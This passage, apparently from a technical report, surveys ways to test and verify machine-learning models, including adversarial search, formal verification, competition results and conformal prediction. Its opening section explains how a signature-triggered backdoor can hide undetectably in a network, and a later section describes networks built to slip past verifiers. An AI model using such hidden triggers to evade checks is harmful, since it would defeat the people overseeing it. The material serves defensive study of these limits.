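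The method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives whatever answer the key holder wants, and otherwise it gives the same answer as the original model. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ, which cryptographers believe no feasible computation can do. The altered model therefore does just as well as the original on any ordinary test.

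For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues hid the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. Efficient tests may then be unable to distinguish a network that resists every small change to its inputs from one that small changes can fool on every input. These results rest on unproven but widely trusted assumptions in cryptography. They also concern sabotage, and give no reason to think that ordinary training produces a signature check by chance. But they rule out a general method for certifying any network from its answers alone.

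*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrowed down who could carry out such an attack. Many attackers can't change the network directly and can only add falsely labeled examples to its training data. If training on those examples teaches the network a secret rule, a defender with as many labeled examples of the rule can run the same training and learn it too, so an attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. The defender still has to obtain those examples, and the proof does not cover a vendor who sets the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training.

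Users can sometimes remove a hidden failure without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer. Random questions usually miss the bad inputs, so the most common answer is the right sum, even though the user never learns which inputs are bad.

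The same approach works for a learned model if the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of certain structured yes-or-no functions. Expected GPA might be close to linear in grades and test scores, but image recognition has no comparable formula. The method removes only planted failures, so a prediction can still be wrong for other reasons.

### Searching for failures

Most cases in random testing are easy. A search uses the result of each trial to choose a harder case. For an image network, attack software can calculate which pixel changes increase the error fastest, make a small change in that direction and repeat. Researchers find many adversarial examples this way.

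For a whole driving system, the search usually takes place in a simulator. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial self-driving truck system in a scene where another vehicle cuts in ahead. The truck never collided in 2,000 runs with random errors added to its estimate of that vehicle's position. By the rule of three, its collision rate in that scene could still have been as high as 0.15%.

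They then tried two kinds of search, each with 1,000 training runs. The first, adaptive stress testing, rewarded a learning program for causing collisions through errors that were as probable as possible. After training, the program caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. The second search trained a generative model on the sequences of errors that had brought the vehicles closest together, used it to generate new sequences, and repeated the process. It produced nine collisions in 300 runs. The researchers attributed only five of these to the planner, because the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other four.

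The figure of 94.6% is not a crash rate. The first search relied on much less probable errors than the second, and its collisions tended to follow a single pattern. Both searches assumed a formula for the position errors, which the researchers meant as an upper limit on the errors of real sensors. They did not check whether the collisions would happen outside the simulator. Still, the searches found faults in the planner that 2,000 random runs had missed.

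Some searches can also estimate how often failures happen. In importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous conditions more common and then corrects for the change. If glare is 100 times as common in the simulation as on the road, each failure in glare counts as a hundredth of a failure. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, one encounter in ten might bring the car within five meters of a pedestrian, one in ten of those might bring it within three, and so on. An event six such steps away has a probability of one in a million, and a tester can estimate the probability of each step from perhaps a thousand runs.

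Raw failure counts can mislead even without such corrections. The same review describes a set of 52 test scenarios, of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 were variants that differed only in objects irrelevant to how the car should drive.

A test run that ends without a failure can also contain useful warnings. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents Foresee, a tool that looks for near misses in such simulations and slightly varies the scene around them. These variations turned many of the near misses into failures.

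The failures a search can find depend on the simulator. A fast, simple simulator typically gives the driving software the exact position of every object, so it can't reveal failures of perception. A detailed one also generates the sensor data but takes longer to run. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, trained a classifier to predict when the two kinds would agree on whether a scenario ends in failure. They used the fast simulator when the classifier predicted agreement and the detailed one otherwise. With the same time budget, they found on average 2.1 times as many failures, all confirmed in the detailed simulator, as a search that used it alone. Both kinds of simulator only approximate real driving, and the disagreements between them suggest how much a result can depend on which one is used.

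An admissions office can't simulate an invented applicant's four years of college, but it can search for suspicious predictions, such as two almost identical applications with very different predicted GPAs. A person would then have to judge whether the model had made a mistake.

### Extrapolating from the tail

Another approach is to measure how close each test case came to failure and extrapolate to rarer, worse cases. Suppose a detector loses sight of a stopped car for more than 0.2 seconds in one encounter in 10, for more than 0.5 seconds in one in 100, and for more than 0.8 seconds in one in 1,000. Each tenfold drop in frequency adds 0.3 seconds. If that pattern continues, a gap of more than 1.4 seconds, long enough to cause a crash in the earlier stopped-car example, will happen about once in 100,000 encounters.

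Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They scored each test prompt by the probability that it would lead to a harmful response, so even prompts that had not yet caused harm were informative. They then fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the risk of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

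Such forecasts use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that relies on only the small part of a sample relevant to the tail, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains. A test of 1,000 prompts therefore yielded only ten points on a graph.

The pattern may also stop holding beyond the data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested. This can happen when a system in use meets a rare, especially risky kind of case that the test set lacks. The line then describes only the common kinds, and drawing it differently cannot supply the missing information. For example, a system's lapses in detecting ordinary cars may be no help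 in predicting whether it will miss an overturned truck.

Schwarzer and Niekum proposed training the model so that its worst cases follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. The method requires training data that include the rare kinds of case, so it would not help with a hazard nobody had thought of.

### Why a failed search is not a proof

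When a search finds no failures, the rule of three does not apply, because the searcher chose the cases instead of drawing them at random. The result doesn't support any particular limit on the failure rate, however many runs the search used. How convincing it is depends on the quality of the search, which can have flaws that its user doesn't notice. It may keep returning to one kind of scene, or it may vary a pedestrian's speed but never her clothing.

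Most searches also need a signal to follow, such as a shrinking distance between two vehicles. If a network fails only in a narrow range of inputs, a search gets no signal until a trial lands in that range. If the failure is triggered only by a valid cryptographic signature, anyone searching without the key gets no signal at all. Searching can prove that a system can fail in the simulator by finding a single collision, but it can't rule out failure, however many searches find nothing. Ruling out failure on every input in a large domain takes a mathematical argument about the network's weights, and for some networks that calculation may be infeasible.

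## Proving a bound on what a network can output

Verification is a mathematical proof that a given network meets a specification on every input in a domain. If f is the network, D is the domain and S is the set of acceptable outputs, the claim to prove is

f(x) is in S for every x in D.

The proof uses the network's weights, so it can cover inputs that nobody has tried. A program called a verifier searches for the proof, and it either proves the claim, finds a counterexample (an input in D with an unacceptable output) or stops without an answer. A verifier is sound if every claim it proves is true, and complete if it can prove or disprove any claim given enough time.

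### A GPA network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a college's model has two inputs, school grades x₁ and a test score x₂, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has two ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

predicted GPA = 2 + h₁ − h₂.

The weights are made up. The unit h₂ lowers the prediction for applicants whose grades are high compared with their test scores. A network might learn to do this from schools that grade generously.

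A sensible specification is that every prediction should be a possible GPA, between 0 and 4.0. Interval arithmetic can prove this by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The prediction is therefore at least 2 + 0 − 1 = 1.0 and at most 2 + 1.5 − 0 = 3.5. These bounds hold for every possible applicant, and computing them takes only about twice as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

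Both limits are sound, but the lower one is loose. A prediction of 1.0 would require h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 for the same applicant. However, h₂ is 1 only for an applicant with perfect grades and the lowest test score, and that applicant's h₁ is 0.5. The limit is loose because interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, even though both depend on the same application. In a deep network, this looseness usually grows from layer to layer.

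Another reasonable rule is that better grades should never lower a prediction, but this network breaks it. For an applicant with x₂ = 0, raising x₁ from 0 to 0.5 leaves h₁ at 0 and raises h₂ to 0.5, so the prediction falls from 2.0 to 1.5. The rule does hold for everyone with a test score of at least 0.25. The matching rule for test scores holds for all applicants, because raising x₂ never lowers h₁ or raises h₂. The model's average error would not show whether either rule holds, because it compares predictions only with outcomes.

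### Bounding each unit with straight lines

Now suppose the college wants to know whether any applicant can get a prediction below 1.4. The interval limit of 1.0 is too loose to answer this. A method called CROWN uses linear relaxation to get tighter limits. For each unit, it keeps two linear formulas instead of a range, one that is never above the unit's output and one that is never below it. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025), a study of electricity grids, explains linear relaxation.

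For h₂, the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph gives

h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.

For h₁, the line a(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) is never above the unit's output, for any slope a between 0 and 1. Putting the two together gives

prediction ≥ 2 + a(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.

The right-hand side is linear, so its lowest value is at a corner of the domain and is easy to compute. With a = 0 or a = 1, that value is 1.0, no better than before. With a = 0.5, the terms in x₁ cancel and leave 1.25 + x₂, so no prediction can be below 1.25.

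The choice of slope therefore matters. Basic CROWN picks slopes by a fixed rule. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient descent, which is also used to train networks, to make the limit as tight as possible. Both are fast, but neither is complete. For example, a limit of 1.25 still doesn't show whether some applicant gets less than 1.4.

### Splitting the problem into cases

A verifier can settle the question by branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and bounds each one. Here it can start by splitting on whether h₁ is active, meaning its input is positive.

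If h₁ is inactive, x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.5, so neither input can exceed 0.5. On this smaller domain, interval arithmetic shows that h₂ is at most 0.5 and the prediction is between 1.5 and 2.0.

If h₁ is active, it equals x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, and the prediction is 1.5 + x₁ + x₂ − h₂. The straight-line limit on h₂ still allows a prediction of 1.25, so this case needs a second split, on whether h₂ is active. If h₂ is inactive, the prediction is 1.5 + x₁ + x₂, which is at least 2.0. If h₂ is active, the prediction is 1.5 + 2x₂, which is at least 1.5.

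No applicant can get less than 1.5, and the applicant with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0 gets 1.5. The exact range is 1.5 to 3.5.

Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with k undecided units may need up to 2ᵏ cases. The problem is NP-hard in general (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, *Clip-and-Verify*, 2025), so no known method avoids this kind of growth on every network. Good verifiers limit the number of cases by bounding each one tightly and dropping it as soon as the bound is good enough. *Clip-and-Verify* does this partly by shrinking the domain after each split, as in the first case above, where both inputs could be at most 0.5. On some problems this cut the number of cases by 96%.

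A mixed-integer program expresses the same choices as equations and inequalities. Each undecided unit gets a variable b that must be 0 or 1. For h₁, with z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, the conditions are

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z, h₁ ≤ 1.5b, h₁ ≤ z + 0.5(1 − b).

Setting b = 0 forces h₁ to be 0, and setting b = 1 forces it to equal z. Standard optimization software can then minimize the prediction under these conditions, returning the exact minimum, 1.5, and a college application that produces it. Giraud and colleagues say that this approach scales poorly and is typically limited to moderately sized networks.

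### What verifiers could do in 2026

The best evidence on scale comes from an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools competed on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit, and the penalty for a wrong answer was 15 times the points for a right one.

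The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, by finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. PyRAT came third with 2,679.

These totals combine two very different kinds of problem. In the first, the network has only a few inputs, so verifiers can cover a large part of the domain or all of it. A well-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 units. When researchers first posed verification problems for these networks, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of about two minutes per problem. Another set of 12 problems required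 proofs over every possible state of a controlled system, with two to six inputs, and three tools solved them all.

A GPA model with a handful of inputs is of this kind, so a college could realistically check a rule about grades for all possible applicants. If the model is a plain regression, the college only needs to check the sign of each coefficient. Rules that compare two applications have also become easier to state, because the 2026 version of the competition's specification format added a way to refer to two runs of the same network.

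Bounds are much harder to prove for image networks. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, but its test problems involve only slight changes to a given picture, in some cases to a single pixel.

One of the organizers, Konstantin Kaulen, contributed networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible. On CIFAR-10, one of them classified 57.19% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the verifier proved that it would classify 35.49% correctly under every change of up to 8 steps out of 255 per pixel value. Bunzel's most robust network scored 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attack at the same setting. The 75.28% isn't directly comparable with the proven 35.49%, because it may include pictures on which a failure exists that the attack didn't find. Still, most of the difference on unaltered pictures must come from the networks themselves.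 Training a network so that proofs succeed currently greatly reduces its accuracy.

The proofs are also slow. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 pictures across six networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 were still undecided. Those alone took almost 35 days of computing. A car that processes ten frames a second cannot wait for a proof about each one, so engineers would have to verify the network beforehand, on stored photographs. Those proofs would almost never apply to a new street scene, because every pixel would have to be within a few brightness steps of the same pixel in a stored photograph.

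Verifiers can also have bugs. To catch these, the competition includes problems with known answers, and the organizers check every counterexample by running the network on it. One tool, Agate, gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, which its developer blamed partly on a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such answers, and α,β-CROWN had one. The organizers eventually want each tool to output its proof in a form that other software can check.

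### Sampled and proven worst cases in power grids

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) measured how far a proven worst case can be from the worst result in testing for neural networks used on electricity grids. A grid operator has to decide how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any station or line. Conventional software solves this optimization problem directly. A trained neural network can approximate the software's answers much faster, but its answers may exceed the limits of a station or line.

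Earlier proofs of this type mostly covered small regions around single inputs. Venzke and colleagues presented theirs as the first worst-case guarantees over an entire input domain for networks that solve this problem. They let each load on the grid vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum and computed the right answer for 100,000 random combinations. They trained networks with three layers of 50 units on 80% of these combinations and tested them on the rest. Then they used a mixed-integer program to find the largest violation anywhere in the domain.

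| Connection points in the grid | Largest overload of a generator in 100,000 samples (MW) | Proven worst case (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 39 | 51.9 | 270.6 |
| 118 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
| 300 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

For the grid with 118 connection points, the average violation on the test set was 8 megawatts. The proven worst case was about 120 times as large, or almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. Across all the grids, the worst cases for generators and lines were on average 6.7 times the largest violations in the samples. The highest ratio was 32.7, for line overloads on the 118-point grid. For a grid with 57 connection points, however, the program proved that no combination of loads in the domain would make the network overload a line. The calculations took about five minutes per network on a laptop.

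Venzke and colleagues took a shortcut that weakens the guarantees. To make the program easier to solve, they fixed more than half of the ReLU units as always active or always inactive, because those units had behaved that way on every sample. But a unit that was inactive for all 100,000 samples could still become active somewhere between them, like the hidden spikes described earlier, and the program would leave out that region. The results still show that sampling badly underestimated the worst case, but the true worst case could be higher than the table's figures.

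Venzke and colleagues also bounded the distance between the network's answer and the right one. The right answer is the solution to a known optimization problem, so they extended the same program with the conditions that define an optimal solution. On the 39-point grid, no generator setting in the samples was off by more than 6.2% of the generator's range, but the proven worst case was 64.4%. For the two largest grids, the program did not finish within three hours. No equivalent set of conditions defines where a pedestrian is standing or what GPA a student will earn.

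The worst cases were at the edges of the domain. The small GPA network's extremes are also at the edges, with its lowest prediction at the minimum test score and its highest where both inputs are at their maximum. One remedy is therefore to train a network on a wider domain than it will be used on. Venzke and colleagues trained networks on loads of 60% to 100%, then recomputed the worst cases for loads between 68% and 92%. On the three grids they examined, every worst case fell to less than a fifth of its original size.

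A carmaker could apply this by training a detector on darker and foggier scenes than its cars are allowed to drive in. A college can't widen its training data as easily, because grades stop at 4.0 and it has no college GPAs for the applicants it rejected. Applicants just above the cutoff are already at the edge of its data, and they are the ones whose decisions a small error would change.

### Training a network to have a low proven limit

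Giraud and colleagues, some of whom belong to the same research group, used the proven limits during training. They studied the full version of the grid problem, which has nonlinear equations, on grids with 57 to 793 connection points. After some initial ordinary training, CROWN repeatedly computes an upper limit on how badly the network could violate each constraint anywhere in the domain. Training then lowers these limits along with the average error.

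After training, the researchers used α,β-CROWN, a verifier, to get tighter limits on violations. It can only check whether a proposed limit holds, so they found each limit by binary search. If the verifier proved that no violation could exceed 1.0, they tried 0.5. If it found a counterexample or ran out of time, they tried a higher value.

The table gives the results for the largest grid, with voltage as a multiple of the grid's normal voltage and power as a multiple of a fixed reference amount.

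| | Ordinary training | Training with proven limits |
|---|---|---|
| Largest voltage violation in 5,000 test cases | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Proven limit on voltage violations | 53.0 | 0.35 |
| Largest generator power violation in 5,000 test cases | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Proven limit on generator power violations | 3,820 | 4.66 |

The proven limits fell enormously, but the largest violations in the test cases did not fall. Unlike the exact results of 2020, these limits can be far above the true worst case, because the verifier had at most 300 seconds for each search. Giraud and colleagues attribute the huge power limits for the ordinary network mainly to loose bounds and too little computing time. Training with proven limits clearly made the network easier to verify, but it is unclear how much this training reduced the true worst case, because nobody knows what it was beforehand.

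A lower proven limit is valuable to someone who has to approve the network. A guarantee that the voltage will be off by no more than 53 times its normal value is useless. A limit of 0.35 times is much closer to what an operator could accept, though Giraud and colleagues say it may still be too high for widespread use. On the smallest grid, the method reduced the proven limit on line overloads from 10.96 to zero. It increased training time moderately, from 20 hours to 28 for the largest grid.

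### Writing a specification for a camera

Engineers specify a grid's limits as numbers, but image recognition has no formal specification for verifying a pedestrian detector. Researchers instead verify image networks against substitutes for the specification they want.

Most of them require the network's answer to stay the same under small changes. One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The verifier has to prove that after any small change to an image, at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object. Such a proof can't reveal a pedestrian whom the detector missed in the original image. Another set covers changes a moving camera would cause, which is closer to what happens on a road. But the movements it allows are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimeter.

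A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate the images. In a set of problems from Stony Brook University, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance. This turns an image problem into one with few inputs, like ACAS Xu. The winning tool proved the bound in 8 of the 21 problems, found counterexamples in 12, and left one unsettled. SobolBox, which relies only on sampled outputs, gave two wrong answers on the same set.

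Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can draw. If the generator never learned to draw an overturned truck, the proof doesn't apply to overturned trucks. The two networks may also disagree because the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance.

Specifications are much easier to write for the parts of a car's software that come after the camera network. Once the software represents a pedestrian as a position and a speed, an engineer can state precisely when the car must brake. The VNN-COMP problems cover networks on their own. Sasaki and colleagues reported in 2026 on a companion competition that covers the behavior of whole systems that a network helps control.

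### Proofs about ideal arithmetic

The calculations for the small GPA network used exact numbers, but computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can differ between machines or between runs.

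Verifiers usually bound the output that exact arithmetic would give. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the output a real machine computes can fall outside such a bound. To test this in practice, they built networks that behave differently depending on the hardware and software that run them. Every verifier they tested, including an earlier version of the CROWN family that now wins the competition, missed the harmful behavior in at least some of these networks.

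Szász and colleagues designed these networks to deceive, so their result doesn't show that ordinary networks produce outputs far outside their proven bounds. For an honestly built GPA model of modest size, rounding should change a prediction by far less than a hundredth of a grade point, and a college could allow for that by asking for a proof with a small margin. No margin protects against sabotage, because a hidden switch can change the output by any amount.

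Rounding also caused trouble at VNN-COMP, because an input very close to the limit can count as a counterexample on one machine and not on another. In 2026 the organizers gave full points for counterexamples that missed the limit by no more than 0.0001, but stopped treating them as evidence against another tool's proof.

Szász and colleagues expect a verifier to need strong assumptions about the machine to give bounds that hold in use. If the machine always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can follow that order and account for each rounding step. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit. A carmaker that installs the same chip and software in every car could meet these conditions more easily than a college whose vendor runs the model on rented servers.

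### Bounding the error against an unknown truth

A verifier can only prove things about a GPA model's predictions, such as that they always lie between 1.5 and 3.5. Bounding the error of those predictions also requires an assumption about students' actual GPAs.

Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, assume a known limit on how fast the true answer can change. Suppose that neither the truth nor the model's prediction changes by more than L per unit of distance between inputs. Take a new input at distance d from the nearest training example, and suppose the model's error at that example is at most e. Between the example and the new input, the truth can move by at most Ld in one direction and the prediction by at most Ld in the other. Therefore

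error at the new input ≤ e + 2Ld.

The limit grows with distance from the training data, so Ataei and colleagues call it distance-aware. A verifier can check whether the model obeys the smoothness limit, but nobody can check in the same way whether the true function does.

In the earlier admissions example, the smoothness limit on expected college GPA was 1 point per point of high-school GPA and 0.002 points per SAT point. Suppose the most similar past student had a high-school GPA 0.1 lower than a new applicant's and an SAT score 50 points lower. Their expected college GPAs can differ by at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the model obeys the same limits, its predictions for them can also differ by at most 0.2, so its error for the new applicant is at most 0.4 larger than its error for the past student.

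The same reasoning gives almost no useful bound for photographs. Two pictures of one street taken a second apart can differ at nearly every pixel, so even the nearest training image is far away. The correct answer can also change abruptly, as it does at the curb.

The simple formula also gives a looser bound than necessary. Ataei and colleagues tightened it with K-DAREK, a type of network that ends in smooth curves called splines. The error of a spline between two known points has a tighter mathematical limit, and the method adds up the possible error layer by layer. In tests on real data, such as property prices, the true values always stayed within the computed limits. An earlier version's limits were also meant to cover the worst case, but they failed in up to 8.2% of cases in some tests. Ataei and colleagues say the earlier version's performance depended on rough choices about how to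 divide the smoothness limit among the layers. The new bounds can also fail if the assumed smoothness limit is too low for the real problem.

Luck is another obstacle in admissions. The formula needs a limit on the model's error in predicting the past student's expected GPA, but the college knows only the GPA the student earned, which might be a full point away. Even if the model's prediction matches the earned GPA exactly, it can be wrong by 1.0 about the expected GPA, and so by 1.4 for the new applicant. The new applicant's own luck could add another 1.0, so the guaranteed range extends 2.4 points either side of the prediction, which covers most or all of the GPA scale. A college that wants a narrower range has to accept that some students' grades will fall outside it.

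## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

A range for a student's GPA can be much narrower if it is allowed to miss a stated share of students. Conformal prediction methods compute such ranges using any model, accurate or not, and require no assumption about how smoothly GPAs vary with grades and test scores.

### Ranking the errors of 99 past students

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs records of past students that were not used to train the model. Suppose a college has 99 such records. It computes the model's absolute error |f(x) − y| on each, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the 90th smallest, q. The range for each new student is then f(x) − q to f(x) + q. If q is 0.7, a prediction of 3.1 becomes a range of 2.4 to 3.8.

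Coverage is the share of cases in which the range contains the true outcome. Here it is at least 90%, which can be proved by ranking the new student's error together with the 99 old ones. If the new student is exchangeable with the old ones, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90/100 chance of ranking 90 or lower, in which case it is no larger than q and the student's GPA lies inside the range.

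Students are exchangeable if every order of their records is equally probable. Knowing which of the 100 records is the new one then doesn't help predict the size of its error. Independent draws from one population are always exchangeable. Students from different years may not be exchangeable. For example, if professors start to grade more harshly, the new student's error will probably rank high among the 100.

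For n past students and a coverage of 1 − α, the college uses the error with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. That rank can't exceed n, so 90% coverage requires at least nine past students, 99% coverage requires at least 99, and a miss rate of one in a billion would require almost a billion.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 students that the college might have drawn, so the true coverage with any one set can be lower. If the students are independent draws, about 6% of sets give ranges that cover less than 85% of new students. *Auditing Construct Overlap in Explainable Machine Learning* (2026), a study of burnout and depression among students, calibrated its 90% ranges on 89 people and warned of slight deviations for this reason.

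### A group that the range never covers

Predicted ranges can cover 90% of cases overall and still miss every case in one group. If that group is 5% of the population, the ranges reach 90% by covering 94.7% of the rest, since 0.95 × 0.947 = 0.90. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predicted ranges for a drug's effect on blood pressure could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

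Model B from the earlier admissions example behaves this way. Its predictions are off by 0.1 for 95% of applicants and by 2.1 for the rest, so the 90th smallest of 99 errors is usually 0.1. The range of ±0.1 covers 95% of students, more than the guaranteed 90%, and is half as wide as the range for Model A. A college that compared the two models by the width of their 90% ranges would choose Model B, even though the true GPA lies two grade points outside the range for 5% of students.

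No method can give every applicant a 90% chance of coverage without either making assumptions about the data or producing nearly useless ranges. Barber and colleagues credit this theorem to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. Suppose no past student had exactly the same file as a new applicant. The true relation between files and GPAs could jump at that file, like the hidden spikes that testing misses, so that students who have it earn 0.5, or 3.9. The college's data would almost certainly look the same either way. To guarantee 90% coverage in all these situations, a method must include every possible GPA in the applicant's range at least 90% of the time, so its ranges must average at least 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6 points in length. For an outcome with no upper or lower limit, the average length is infinite. The only exception is for files that many students share exactly.

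*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the mean and median outcome of people with the same inputs, so a college can't avoid the problem by asking for a range for an applicant's expected GPA instead.

Barber and colleagues then studied a weaker goal, which is 90% coverage in every subpopulation that makes up at least 5% of students. One crude method achieves it. If ranges have 99.5% coverage overall, they miss at most 0.5% of students, and even if all of those students belong to one group of 5%, they are only a tenth of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. Let L(p) be the shortest average length that achieves coverage p when the distribution is known. If the inputs vary continuously, any method with this guarantee has an average length of at least

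min over c from 0 to 1 of [0.9 / (1 − 0.1c)] × L(1 − 0.005c).

This is at least nine-tenths of L(0.995). To protect every possible group at the 90% level, the college has to give all its students ranges almost as wide as those needed for 99.5% coverage.

Guaranteeing coverage for a limited list of groups requires much less data. If the college names the groups in advance, such as by type of high school, it can rank the errors separately within each one. Each group then needs at least nine past students for 90% coverage, and many more for a stable result. When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues give each student the widest of the ranges calculated for their groups. Their method can also cover groups such as "all students similar to this one," if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data.

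For Model B, the useful way to group students is again by predicted GPA. Those predicted to get 1.9 or lower would all get a range of ±2.1, so a prediction of 1.05 would become a range of 0 to 3.15. An admissions officer could then see that this applicant might be capable of a 3.0. The college would need records of a few hundred past students, so that at least nine fell into that group.

### Avoiding all of a pedestrian's likely paths

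A similar method works for outputs more complicated than a single number. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car whose network predicts where a pedestrian will walk. The network outputs a set of possible paths instead of one, and the car avoids all of them. If the set contains the true path in 99% of encounters and the car can always avoid the whole set, it avoids the pedestrian in at least 99% of encounters.

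PAC stands for "probably approximately correct." The set is "approximately" correct because it may miss the truth in at most a share ε of cases, and only "probably" so because there is a small chance, δ, that the calibration data were so unrepresentative that the true miss rate is higher than ε.

The network assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the set contains every outcome whose probability is above a threshold. Park and colleagues choose the highest threshold that leaves out the truth in at most k of n calibration cases. Here k is the largest whole number for which

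Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ < δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The sum is the chance of k or fewer misses in n independent cases when the true miss rate is ε.

The college can apply this to its 99 students with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The sum is 0.025 for k = 4 and 0.061 for k = 5, so at most four errors may lie outside the range. The college therefore uses the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th, and can be about 97% confident that its range covers at least 90% of new students.

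If the set must not miss any calibration case, n must be about ln(1/δ)/ε. For δ = 5% this is about 3/ε, which is the rule of three again. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses random sampling to tighten the bounds on a network's output. The tightened bounds hold with at least 99% confidence, whereas a full proof allows no exceptions.

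Park and colleagues tested their sets on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with ε = 0.01, δ = 0.00001 and 20,000 calibration images. The sets did not contain the correct label for 0.66% of test images with one network and 0.61% with another. With a third network, the sets were much larger for images that the network mislabeled, so a large set is a useful warning of a possible error. A simpler method, which treated each network's probabilities as accurate and added labels until the total reached 99%, did not reliably achieve 99% coverage.

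They also tested the method on tracking objects in video. The evidence there is weaker because the theorem requires independent examples, and these were pairs of neighboring frames from only 99 videos.

A miss rate of 1% is high for pedestrians. If a car meets 100 pedestrians a day, about one of them would leave the predicted set. Most of those people would not walk into the car's path, but the guarantee doesn't limit how many do. Reducing ε makes the set larger, and once the set covers the road, the car can only stop.

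### A warning system that misses few dangers

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that warns a driver when another road user is about to come too close. The system uses Trajectron++, a program that forecasts how road users will move. The researchers collected past situations that had turned out to be dangerous and recorded how close Trajectron++ had predicted the other road user would come. They then ranked each new predicted distance among the recorded ones.

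Suppose they have 30 dangerous examples and want to miss at most 5% of dangers. The system stays silent only if the new forecast looks safer than all 30. By the same ranking argument as before, a dangerous situation has a 1 in 31 chance, or about 3.2%, of looking safer than all 30. The calculation uses only dangerous examples, so the limit holds even if danger is much rarer on the road than in the data.

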